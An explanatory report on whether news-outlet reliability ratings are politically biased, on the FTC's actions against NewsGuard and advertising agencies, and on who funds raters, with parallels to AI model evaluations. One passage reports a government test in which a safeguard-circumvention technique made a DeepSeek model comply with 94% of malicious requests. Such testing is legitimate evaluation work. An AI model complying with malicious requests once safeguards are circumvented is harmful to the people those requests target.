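Gordon Pennycook and David Rand replaced the experts with ordinary Americans. In two surveys of about 1,000 people each, which they published in 2019, participants rated how much they trusted 60 news sites. The researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight. MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* gives these average ratings from one of the surveys, on a scale from 1 to 5:

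| Source | Democrats | Republicans | Both, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Fox News | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Highly partisan sites | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fake news sites | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Republicans trusted MSNBC more than Breitbart, and Democrats trusted Fox News more than Daily Kos. The balanced ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. This is good evidence that experts don't distrust the worst sites merely because of their politics.

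The survey is much weaker evidence about mainstream conservative outlets. With the parties weighted equally, respondents trusted Fox News slightly more than mainstream outlets as a whole, while the fact-checkers in Lin's data rated it below both the *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*. The survey doesn't show who is right, because trust isn't the same as accuracy, but it doesn't support the experts on this point.

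A high correlation can also hide a large bias. Suppose that half of all outlets lean right, that the two sides are equally good, and that the outlets' true scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. If an otherwise perfect rater took 24 points off every right-leaning outlet, its scores would still have a correlation of 0.90 with the true ones. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, argue that bias is unlikely to explain the low ratings of right-leaning outlets, partly because the ratings of politically balanced groups correlate so strongly with those of fact-checkers and NewsGuard. Their argument would be stronger if they also showed that the gap between left and right is about as large in the balanced groups' ratings as in those of fact-checkers and NewsGuard.

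Another weakness is that people tend to distrust sites they have never heard of. When Pennycook and Rand left out ratings from people who didn't know a site, the crowd became much worse at telling good sites from bad ones. Rand says this is because most people who know fake news sites like them. But a crowd that distrusts unfamiliar names will also mark down a careful new outlet.

A 2024 study by Mosleh, Rand and others comes closer to comparing the size of the gap. The researchers sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 US election, half with a pro-Trump hashtag and half with a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the first group and 4.5% of the second, according to MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024). The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites,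 whether eight fact-checkers or a politically balanced group of laypeople judged the quality.

According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, the laypeople were a sample of 970 Americans, and the Trump group still shared far more low-quality links when the researchers used only the ratings from Republicans in that sample. It's hard to blame that result on liberal reviewers. The researchers also found the pattern in seven other datasets, which included people from 16 countries.

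The study measured what people shared, though, not whether each outlet's score was fair. It also used the same 60 sites as the earlier surveys. If the popular fake sites on that list mostly appealed to the right, Trump supporters would share more of them even if the left had as many bad sites that weren't on the list. The researchers warn that people who post about politics aren't typical of the public, and that the pattern may differ at other times.

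### Building balance into the rating

Ad Fontes's politically mixed panels make it harder for one side to control a score, but each article needs three people, so the company can rate fewer articles for the same money. The panels also haven't removed the gap in scores between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. That gap may reflect a real difference between the outlets, the criteria may cause it, or the right-leaning reviewers may be more moderate than the outlets they rate.

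AllSides's blind surveys work because readers can often recognise a political slant from the words alone. Readers usually can't tell whether a quotation is genuine or a statistic is right, so the same method would measure accuracy poorly, which AllSides doesn't rate.

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users write notes on posts they consider misleading. Other users vote on whether each note is helpful, and the software publishes it only if people who normally disagree find it helpful, so a large majority from one side isn't enough.

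*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024. Republicans had written 60% of the posts with a proposed note, and 70% of those whose note was rated helpful. The imbalance grew even though a helpful rating requires agreement, which should have shrunk it if Democratic volunteers were picking on Republicans. Democrats wrote the larger share of a random sample of posts, so Republicans posting more doesn't explain the imbalance. The result makes a real difference between the two sides more plausible, but it doesn't show that any outlet's score is right, because it concerns individual posts.

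The agreement rule greatly reduces coverage. Only 19,569 of the proposed notes, or 9%, were rated helpful. Some of the rest were surely bad, such as many of the 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, only 13 of which were rated helpful. But a correct note can also fail if one side firmly believes the false claim, and that may be when readers most need the note. *Realtime user ratings as a strategy for combatting misinformation* also points out that a falsehood can spread while a note waits for votes. Delay would matter less for outlet ratings, because a newsroom's habits change slowly.

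### Contested questions in tests of AI models

Many tests of AI models need an answer key, and whoever writes the key can introduce a political bias on contested questions. For example, a test might ask whether a minimum wage rise destroyed jobs. If the key's answer is no but the research is divided, a model that describes the disagreement may lose points even though its answer is better.

The choice of questions can also bias a rating. NewsGuard tests chatbots on ten false claims at a time. If eight of them appealed to conservatives, a chatbot that readily repeated conservative rumours would do worse than one that repeated liberal rumours just as readily. A tester can reduce this bias by having reviewers from both sides choose the claims and write the answers, and by dropping questions on which they can't agree. As with Community Notes, however, this leaves out the most disputed subjects.

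MASK, an honesty test, partly avoids the problem by comparing a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. This can show that a model's answers about the minimum wage are inconsistent without anyone having to decide which answer is right. MASK's separate accuracy score does require an answer key, so a politically slanted key would distort that score more than the honesty score.

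The *China Daily* problem could also arise when rating AI models. If a test counts only claims that clear evidence disproves, a model could repeat a government's official line on events the government has covered up without losing points. Testers could score such questions separately and give credit to a model that explains why the evidence is missing.

Anthropic and OpenAI also published tests of their own models' political even-handedness in 2025. Anthropic's method uses pairs of requests from opposite political sides. For example, a tester might ask for one essay in favour of stricter gun laws and another against them, then compare how willingly and thoroughly the model answered each. This is a cleaner version of matching outlets, because the tester can change the political side and keep almost everything else the same.

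But treating both sides equally isn't always correct. A model that wrote equally confident essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would be even-handed but wrong. The developer also decides which topics count as legitimate disputes, and an AI grader may share the political lean of the model it grades. Outsiders can check some of this if the developer publishes its prompts and grading instructions, which is more than outlet raters usually publish.

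Outlet ratings could also shape AI models directly. The *Free Beacon* warned that a model trained on NewsGuard's scores would inherit NewsGuard's judgments, including those about *China Daily*. Skibinski replied that AI companies license only the part of the data that covers Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources, not the ratings of American sites. Anthropic and Microsoft said they don't train their models on NewsGuard's data at all.

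### The views of AI scorecard reviewers

The AI Safety Index faces a similar charge of bias, though over AI policy rather than left and right. The Future of Life Institute, which runs the index, campaigns on AI policy and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Some of the index's reviewers campaign too. According to the institute, Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a youth organisation that advocates AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the risks of AI. Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

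These views can affect what counts as good conduct. The institute lists OpenAI's call for global institutions that could slow AI development among its "progress highlights". Someone who thought such institutions would do more harm than good wouldn't count that call as progress. Reviewers also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". A reviewer who considered defence work a public duty might have praised Anthropic for them.

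The best defence of the panel is that people who know enough to grade AI safety usually have opinions about it. Excluding everyone who has taken a public position would rule out many leading experts, and many of those left would work for the companies or depend on them for money. The institute also names its reviewers and describes their roles, so readers can take their views into account. One reviewer leads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The three companies with failing grades come from the United States, China and Europe, which makes simple national favouritism unlikely.

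The reviewers' concern about extreme risks also seems to lower the grades more than it changes their order. A sceptic would probably object most to the existential safety domain, since someone who expects AI to remain well below human ability would see little need for a plan to control it. Going by the published grades, leaving that domain out would raise Anthropic from a C+ to a B-. But the ranking would stay the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud might swap places.

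This calculation can't show whether the reviewers' opinions influenced the other five domains. Testing that would require comparing the grades of reviewers who campaign with those of reviewers who don't, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. With only seven reviewers, the comparison would be weak anyway. A second panel of qualified people who doubt that AI poses an existential risk could grade the same evidence. If it ranked the companies in the same order, the charge of bias would be much weaker, even if its grades were higher.

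## What happens when governments and rated parties fight back?

News outlets that sue an American rater over a low score will probably lose, because US courts treat ratings as opinion. Low-rated outlets and their political allies have had much more success against the businesses that use ratings. Between September 2025 and mid-2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, reached settlements with all the largest advertising agencies. The settlements stop the agencies from choosing news sites by reliability unless a client tells them to. No court has decided whether the ratings were unfair or whether using them broke the law.

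### Suing over a score

In 2023, the left-wing website Consortium News sued NewsGuard for defamation and also sued the US government, which had paid NewsGuard for its work. A federal court in New York dismissed the case in March 2025. The court held that the ratings were protected opinion and likened them to a newspaper's editorial section, as NewsGuard recounts in its own lawsuit against the FTC. To win such a case, an outlet would probably need to show that the rater had stated a false fact, such as that the outlet had invented an interview, and not just that its score was too low.

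### Newsmax's campaign

Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with one of NewsGuard's lowest scores, began telling its audience in 2022 that NewsGuard was biased, and it lobbied Congress to investigate. Several committees did so after Republicans took control of the House in 2023. NewsGuard says two of the investigations went no further once it presented its evidence, but a third committee published a staff report accusing NewsGuard of bias.

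NewsGuard suspects a commercial motive for Newsmax's lobbying, because Newsmax competes for advertisers with conservative outlets that have higher scores, such as Fox News. That may be true, but an outlet that could lose advertising over a score it thinks unfair still has good reason to object. NewsGuard accepts Newsmax's right to lobby but objects to officials using government power on the company's behalf.

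In November 2024, Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission called NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel". That same month, Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner at the Federal Trade Commission, wrote that NewsGuard had led advertising boycotts that might break competition law. President Trump made both men chairs of their agencies in January 2025.

### The demand for records

On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. It had 31 parts and covered the company's whole history, back to January 2018. The FTC wanted documents about every rating, NewsGuard's financial reports, the names of its customers, and its communications with them. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages. It says its legal costs came to almost 30% of its revenue from brand safety, the service that helps advertisers avoid sites that could damage their reputation.

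In January 2026, NewsGuard asked the FTC to cancel the demand. Ferguson refused in March, in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. NewsGuard had accused him of retaliating against it for its ratings, so he was ruling on his own motives.

The two sides describe what remained of the demand very differently. NewsGuard says FTC staff repeated their most intrusive requests in January, including one for the identities of all its subscribers. Ferguson replies that the staff had dropped all but five of the demand's 31 parts, no longer wanted financial records, and had excluded customers who were private individuals. His account is more specific, and NewsGuard had acknowledged some of these concessions in its petition. But the remaining parts covered NewsGuard's business customers and how it develops its methods, which were among the things it most wanted to protect.

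Ferguson also argues that the FTC didn't single NewsGuard out. NewsGuard was one of 17 organisations with outstanding FTC demands, including advertising agencies and trade associations that don't rate news. This is decent evidence that the FTC had a wider investigation in mind, but it doesn't rule out retaliation, because an agency can have a real interest in an industry and still choose some of its targets for their views.

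Ferguson's other main argument is that NewsGuard hadn't changed what it published in the nine months since the demand arrived. But by that reasoning, a rater that refuses to back down would have a weaker case than one that gives in. Ferguson regards legal costs as a normal part of any investigation. According to NewsGuard, he said in April 2025, when discussing the FTC's powers over online censorship, that its investigations "are expensive when applied to you even if we don't win".

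### What the agencies agreed to

The FTC's review of a merger gave it a second way to act. The advertising group Omnicom wanted to buy a competitor, Interpublic, for $13.5 billion. They were the third and fourth largest buyers of advertising space for clients, and *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) warned that the merger would concentrate the market further. The FTC allowed the merger on conditions. The first draft of these conditions, from June 2025, barred Omnicom from making agreements to direct clients' advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints.

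Newsmax complained that the order's ban on political criteria would still let Omnicom use NewsGuard. The complaint is awkward because Newsmax calls NewsGuard's ratings political, and the ban should then have covered them. Newsmax could answer that a hidden political motive is hard to prove, so the order needed to be more explicit.

The FTC's final order of September 2025 is more explicit than the draft. It treats judgments about whether news is true as "political or ideological viewpoints", and adds adherence to journalistic standards as a separate ground. NewsGuard says that only Newsmax and groups it funds had asked for such a change, but Ferguson also cites a comment from GB News, a British channel that NewsGuard marked down in 2024. The final order also keeps the draft's political language and broadens the definition, contrary to NewsGuard's claim that the FTC removed that language.

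The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars Omnicom from sorting US publishers by political or ideological viewpoint (including labels such as "misinformation"), adherence to journalistic standards set by an outside organisation, or commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion. Omnicom may not agree with others to steer advertising on these grounds, and its media-buying businesses may not use lists or ratings based on them to decide where ads go. The ban does not cover fraudulent content.

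An agency may still use a list that a particular client expressly asks for, even one based on politics. The FTC later reached a similar settlement with the agency WPP, but the *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) differs from the Omnicom order in two ways.

| May the agency… | Omnicom | WPP |
|---|---|---|
| apply NewsGuard's ratings to every client's campaign by default? | No | No |
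| follow a list of sites that one client drew up for itself? | Yes | Yes |
| use NewsGuard's existing ratings because a client expressly asked? | Unclear | Yes |
| offer one client's list of unreliable news sites to another client? | No | No |
| agree with a rival agency to restrict business with a news site on grounds other than the three listed? | The order doesn't say | No |
| keep ads off fraudulent sites? | Yes | Yes |

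The third row depends on a small difference in wording. Omnicom may use lists "developed" at a client's direction, while WPP may use lists "developed, acquired, or adopted" at a client's direction. NewsGuard develops its ratings for general sale, so they fit WPP's wording much better.

NewsGuard calls the Omnicom order a blacklist, which is too strong a word for the WPP version, since any client can ask for the ratings. But an agency that can't use them by default has less reason to buy them, and a client that has never heard of NewsGuard won't ask. Each agency must also report to the FTC how often a publisher appears on clients' politically based exclusion lists, which may make clients more reluctant to keep such lists. NewsGuard says one long-standing customer decided not to renew its contract after the Omnicom order, citing "recent developments". *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom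 Ad Agency Merger*, by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, argues that the order's main purpose is to frighten agencies and that advertisers may lose most.

### Did the agencies collude?

NewsGuard, represented by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, sued the FTC in February 2026. It asked a federal court in Washington to block both the demand for records and the Omnicom condition. In April, while that case was still open, the FTC and eight states sued WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, which all settled immediately. The agency Havas settled in June and was, according to the FTC, the last of the "Big Six" to come under such an order. A federal court in Texas approved all four settlements.

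The FTC's *Complaint* (2026) argues that these companies should have competed to offer clients the best protection from unsuitable sites. It alleges that from 2018 they instead worked through two trade bodies to agree on a common "Brand Safety Floor", and that sites that fell below it, including for "misinformation", risked losing advertising from all of them. It quotes a trade association executive who said that on safety, "media agencies have to put competition aside". In 2023 the Big Six handled about $81 billion of US advertising, or 52% of the total.

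This is a serious argument. A website that one agency avoids can still sell ad space through the others, but if all six agree to avoid it, it may lose half its market, and an advertiser who prefers a different standard can't get one by switching to another large agency. Such an agreement would be a problem even if every site below the floor deserved its rating.

But no court has tested the argument because of the settlements, and WPP neither admitted nor denied the charges. Less than three weeks before the FTC sued, Judge Jane Boyle of the same Texas district dismissed a similar case, in which the social network X accused an advertisers' federation and several large companies of an illegal boycott. She found that X had failed to show any harm under competition law, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). She also ruled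 that X would have had no antitrust claim even if its allegations were true, as MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* reported. The ruling is a bad sign for publishers who want to sue over lost advertising, but it's less of a problem for the FTC, which also argues that the loss of competition between agencies harms advertisers.

NewsGuard's role in the alleged collusion is unclear. The FTC sued only agencies and describes the groups that campaigned against misinformation, including NewsGuard, as relatively small. NewsGuard says it has less than 0.1% of the market for brand-safety tools. But the complaint also describes agencies telling one another how they use NewsGuard, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. If competitors know which rating the others use, and at what threshold, they can act together without much discussion, even if the rater doesn't know.

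The FTC's remedy also goes further than its theory of collusion requires. The FTC could have banned agreements between agencies and left each one free to choose its own standards. Instead, its orders stop each agency from using reliability ratings by default, even if none of its rivals uses them. An agency that wanted to win clients with stricter checks on news sites now can't build NewsGuard into its standard service, although the FTC says it wants agencies to compete on safety. The FTC could answer that, in such a concentrated market, separate decisions to use the same rating would have nearly the same effect as an agreement.

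### The free-speech argument

NewsGuard argues that its ratings are journalism and that the US Constitution prevents the government from punishing it for them. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court said the government may not change private speech to achieve its preferred political balance. If NewsGuard is right, the evidence about political bias in its ratings doesn't affect the case, because the government could not legally correct any bias.

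Ferguson replies that the FTC is regulating advertising deals, not opinions. NewsGuard can still publish any score it likes, and the orders do not name it and apply to any similar rater. He also doubts that NewsGuard can claim a journalist's right to withhold its records, since it licenses its ratings to paying customers rather than publishing them for everyone. By that reasoning, a newspaper with a paywall might have less protection than a free one, although Ferguson could respond that a newspaper writes for the public, while NewsGuard sells much of its data to businesses.

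The FTC's orders depend on what a rating is about. An agency can still decide for all its clients to avoid sites that load slowly or carry too many ads, but not sites that an outside rater considers untruthful. This is a difficulty for the FTC because a rule against collusion wouldn't need that distinction. The FTC can say that the agencies colluded about misinformation in particular, but it would then have to show that each agency's separate use of ratings was part of the collusion.

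Some objections came from people with no stake in NewsGuard. TechFreedom (2025), a technology policy group, reminded the FTC that its Republican chairs had resisted earlier calls to police political speech. Ferguson himself wrote in late 2024 that no government agency should do so.

### Why NewsGuard has struggled in court

The FTC withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records on 16 April 2026, the day after it announced the settlements with the three agencies. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the FTC told the court the settlements had "resolved the issues related to NewsGuard". NewsGuard replied that the settlements made things worse, because three more of its potential customers now faced the same restrictions as Omnicom.

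Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused to issue a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the FTC's measures while the case continued. An attorney for NewsGuard said the company had failed to show irreparable harm, which a later judgment couldn't put right. Friedrich had also seemed to doubt whether a company could challenge this kind of demand in court, as Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation* reported. NewsGuard may ask for an injunction again, but it appealed at once.

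The appeals court also focused on harm when it heard the case on 6 October 2026. The judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what damage the investigation and the merger settlement had done, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court had not published a decision by early December.

Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media, did better against a similar FTC demand. It had reported that X placed companies' ads beside pro-Nazi posts. A federal judge blocked the demand in August 2025 and called the case a "straightforward First Amendment violation". The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that decision in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025). The FTC withdrew this demand too on 16 April, and Media Matters accused it of trying to "avoid an adverse decision", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

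Ferguson points out that Media Matters could name a particular article that it said had provoked the FTC, while NewsGuard, which publishes ratings all the time, named none. This puts raters at a disadvantage because they have no single publication date to compare with the date of the government's response. The cases also differ in that the FTC had dropped its demand by the time Friedrich ruled on NewsGuard's request. An agency can therefore impose large legal costs on a rater and withdraw before a judge rules on its motives.

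### The Global Disinformation Index

GDI was more exposed, because public money had helped pay for its work. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, had funded both GDI and NewsGuard. In its 2022 assessment of American sites, GDI placed two conservative outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, among the ten riskiest. The two outlets and the state of Texas sued the State Department in December 2023, arguing that it had helped fund and promote tools that cut off the outlets' advertising.

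They had good reason to sue the government instead of the raters. A private organisation may publish its opinion of a news site, but officials may not pay someone else to suppress speech that they couldn't lawfully suppress themselves. It is hard to show that the money had this purpose or effect, since a grant for studying Russian propaganda doesn't make the government responsible for everything the recipient publishes. Consortium News had also made a claim against the government and lost.

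The Daily Wire's suit ended in April 2026 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. By then the Trump administration, which shared many of the outlets' complaints, ran the State Department. The decree is weak evidence that the original grants were illegal, because the two sides largely agreed by the end and nobody in the case had much reason to defend GDI.

GDI has had other trouble with the US government. In September 2025, it asked the FTC to cancel a 29-part demand the commission had sent it. That December, the State Department barred GDI's chief executive, Clare Melford, and four other Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor people. A US court ruled against the visa measures in July 2026. It's hard to tell how much political pressure contributed to GDI's move away from rating sites.

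### What turns a rating into a target

A low score may annoy an outlet, but it gives a government little to act on if only readers use it. NewsGuard and GDI became easier to attack because large advertising intermediaries could use their ratings together, so regulators could argue that competition had suffered. The government had also paid the raters, so outlets could argue that officials were censoring them through a private company.

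Neither reason is enough without political will. The advertising agencies began cooperating on safety in 2018, and the Global Engagement Center's payments were publicly known well before 2025, but the FTC acted only under a chairman who already wanted to investigate. A group can also attract this kind of attention without issuing ratings. Media Matters publishes articles, but like NewsGuard, it had influence over advertisers.

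A rater can refuse government money, but it has much less control over what its customers do. Even if NewsGuard had told agencies to set their own thresholds, they might still have discussed them with each other. A rater also needs powerful customers for its scores to matter, so avoiding this risk entirely would mean giving up most of its influence.

### Pressure on those who judge AI

Developers could make the same argument against AI scorecards if large customers acted on them together. Suppose the five biggest insurers of technology companies agreed not to cover any business that used a model from a developer with a grade below C. The developer could say that the insurers had stopped competing, without having to show that its grade was wrong. It would have a much weaker case if each insurer studied the scorecard and set its own terms.

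Benchmarks written by the industry itself carry a related risk. MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate grades, includes competing companies. Shared tests are useful and usually legal, and a benchmark doesn't oblige anyone to reject a model. But if MLCommons members also agreed not to buy or sell models below a certain grade, the arrangement would look much more like the FTC's account of the Brand Safety Floor.

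Governments are also large customers for AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order, called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that should not distort a model's answers. Developers can meet part of the requirement by disclosing information such as a model's instructions and test results. The White House budget office issued guidance for agencies that December.

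This may seem inconsistent with the FTC's orders, since the government is choosing products by its own judgments about truth and ideology. A defender could reply that the FTC also lets each advertiser choose for itself, and that the government is only one customer. But it is a very large customer, and a developer might change a model for everybody to keep its federal contracts. Developers could then have little interest in a scorecard that measures political neutrality differently from the government.

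Governments may also object to the conduct that a scorecard rewards. In 2026, Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on using its model for lethal autonomous warfare and the surveillance of Americans. The refusal led to a public break with the Defense Department and a case before a federal appeals court, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review*. Reviewers who gave points for such restrictions would be taking a side in that dispute, even if they were thinking only of safety.

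Officials can also use a published test against the companies whose models it covers. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after someone asked several chatbots to rank recent presidents on antisemitism and some put Trump last. Bailey suggested that the companies might be misleading consumers by presenting such answers as objective. A ranking like this is an opinion, much as an outlet rating is. A tester who includes similar questions in a scorecard may give officials material for an investigation, even without intending to.

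In other cases the government is the rater. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When evaluators used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

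A department that promotes American industry has an obvious interest in such a result, but a gap of 94% to 8% is too large to blame on small choices in the method. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so researchers elsewhere can run similar tests.

AI developers have legal powers too. In 2025, during its court battle with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its plans to restructure. They included Encode, whose leader, Sneha Revanur, is a reviewer for the AI Safety Index, and the Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their promises. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. That was a fair question to ask Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring. But OpenAI also asked Encode for its communications about a Californian AI safety bill, which had much less to do with Musk's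 lawsuit.

OpenAI can afford years of litigation over such demands, but the Midas Project is tiny, and its founder said that insurers refused to cover it after the subpoenas. A scorecard maker that small might soften a grade to avoid the legal expense, and readers would have no way of knowing.

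## Who pays the raters, and does it change the ratings?

When a company chooses and pays the people who judge it, they tend to judge it too kindly. The best evidence comes from pollution audits and credit ratings, because nobody seems to have run a comparable test on ratings of news outlets or AI models. Most outlet raters avoid the problem by selling their ratings to the people who use them, or by relying on grants and donations. These sources of money can create other incentives to skew ratings, though there is little evidence that they have changed any scores. Some AI assessors refuse developers' money but still depend on developers for access to unreleased models and internal records.

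### Who pays the outlet raters?

| Rater | Who pays | Main temptation |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Technology and advertising companies, schools, hospitals, researchers, individual subscribers | To make unreliable news look like a bigger problem than it is |
| Global Disinformation Index | Foundations, companies that license its data and, in the past, governments | To find a lot of whatever its funders worry about |
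| Media Bias/Fact Check | Donors, and advertisers on its own website | To publish ratings that attract visitors |
| Ad Fontes Media | Advertisers, schools and others who buy its data and charts | To find enough acceptable outlets for advertisers to use |
| AllSides | Members, advertisers and organisations that buy its ratings | To keep its chart looking balanced |
| Journalism Trust Initiative | Outlets pay the firms that audit them | For the audit firm, to pass an outlet so that it comes back |

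NewsGuard doesn't charge publishers for rating them, and it bars reviewers from working on outlets in which they have a conflict of interest, according to NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings*. Selling to many kinds of customers also helps protect the ratings, because a hospital or a search engine rarely has a reason to care about one newspaper's score.

But all these customers have more reason to buy ratings if they think unreliable news is a serious problem. In its lawsuit against the FTC, NewsGuard cites an estimate it made with the analytics firm Comscore that advertisers unintentionally spend $2.6 billion a year on untrustworthy websites. The estimate may be right, but it also gives advertisers a reason to buy NewsGuard's ratings, and the two companies decided which sites counted as untrustworthy.

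NewsGuard lists the kinds of customers it has and names its outside investors in order of their stakes, but it doesn't say how much each customer pays. When a reporter asked about sales of its data on false claims, an executive said the company doesn't discuss the details of its agreements, according to Blaze News. So outsiders can't tell whether any one customer pays enough to influence NewsGuard. The FTC's restrictions on advertising agencies have given the company more reason to look for money elsewhere.

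NewsGuard says its investors have no say in its ratings. One of them is the Knight Foundation. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups, lists the foundation as a funder of GDI too. When two raters agree, it's useful to know whether they have a common funder, though having one doesn't mean they reach their judgments together.

Governments used to give GDI much of its known funding. The British Foreign Office paid it about £2.6 million between 2019 and 2022, according to a parliamentary answer cited by the Free Speech Union, a campaign group that opposes GDI. The US State Department gave it $330,000, according to a Washington Examiner report cited by InfluenceWatch. The British funding had stopped before ministers came under pressure over it. David Cameron, then foreign secretary, wrote that his department had not funded GDI since 2023 and had no plans to do so,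 according to Mediaite's *UK Government Pulls Plug On Funding For Global Disinformation Index*.

The House Committee on Small Business (2024) accused the US government of funding groups that try to cut off news outlets' income because of their lawful speech. The European Conservative's *Who Funds the Defunders?* asks how GDI can call itself independent if it depends on public money. The question is fair even if no official ever asked for a particular score, because a rater that hopes to renew a government grant has a reason to be gentle with outlets that support the government and hard on those the government sees as a threat.

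In a failed 2022 application, GDI proposed using its ratings to influence outlets' advertising revenue, search rankings and access to platforms in three countries. Officials at the US development agency USAID reviewed the plan that September, and one wrote, "This is not what we need right now at all", according to IBTimes UK's *'Not What We Need Right Now'* (2026). The officials wanted software for analysing social media first. In this case at least, they don't seem to have been eager to direct a campaign against news outlets, but their reply shows how a funder's needs can decide which projects go ahead.

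Private grants can have the same effect. The Ford Foundation gave GDI $400,000 in June 2024 and another $300,000 in September 2025. According to the foundation's *Core support for the Global Disinformation Index’s U.S. work*, the money is for improving the information in major AI models and making online advertising more transparent. GDI's move away from rating news sites fits that purpose, although the foundation may have backed a change that GDI already wanted.

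The smaller raters have different incentives. Media Bias/Fact Check earns advertising money when people visit its website, so it gains more from rating an outlet that people argue about than an obscure one. Few advertisers would buy Ad Fontes Media's ratings if it told them to avoid most of the news. AllSides needs people on both sides of politics to think it fair, and it might lose some of those people if an honest review moved many outlets out of the centre in the same direction.

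None of these raters takes its main income from the outlets it scores, but an outlet seeking a Journalism Trust Initiative certificate pays its own auditor. Even if the audit firm is honest, an outlet that fails can hire a different firm next time.

### What happens when the rated party pays?

The Indian state of Gujarat has used a similar arrangement for pollution audits since 1996. Factories with a high potential to pollute must get an outside audit every year, and each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a different arrangement would make the audits more honest.

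Under the old system, factories that reported a payment had paid an average of only 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. This happened despite respectable rules. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban those who filed false reports.

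The researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
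- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also commissioned surprise re-checks of some factories under the old system. For one air pollutant, soot and dust from boilers, auditors under that system had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, but the re-checks found that only 41% were. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

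Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the re-checks did. The reforms cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories in the reformed group, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Pollution also fell. Six months after the last audits, average pollution in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest factories. Those factories had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator could fine factories or cut off their electricity and saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters.

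The experiment can't show which reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all together. They argue that each would be weaker alone. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements, and re-checks would have less effect if auditors won business by being lenient. Even together, the reforms didn't end false reporting. In the reformed group, 39% of the auditors' readings for soot and dust still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

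Emissions are also easier to re-check than news ratings. If two engineers measure the same pollutant and get very different results, at least one of them has probably made a mistake or lied, whereas two reviewers who disagree about whether a website separates news from opinion may both have worked carefully. Re-checks would still show whether a firm consistently passes outlets that other firms would fail. The Journalism Trust Initiative could use them for its certificates and also assign the auditors itself.

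Credit ratings are a closer comparison because they depend more on judgment. A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The agencies once sold their ratings to investors, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed for corporate bonds in 1974. Charging the issuer is known as issuer-pays.

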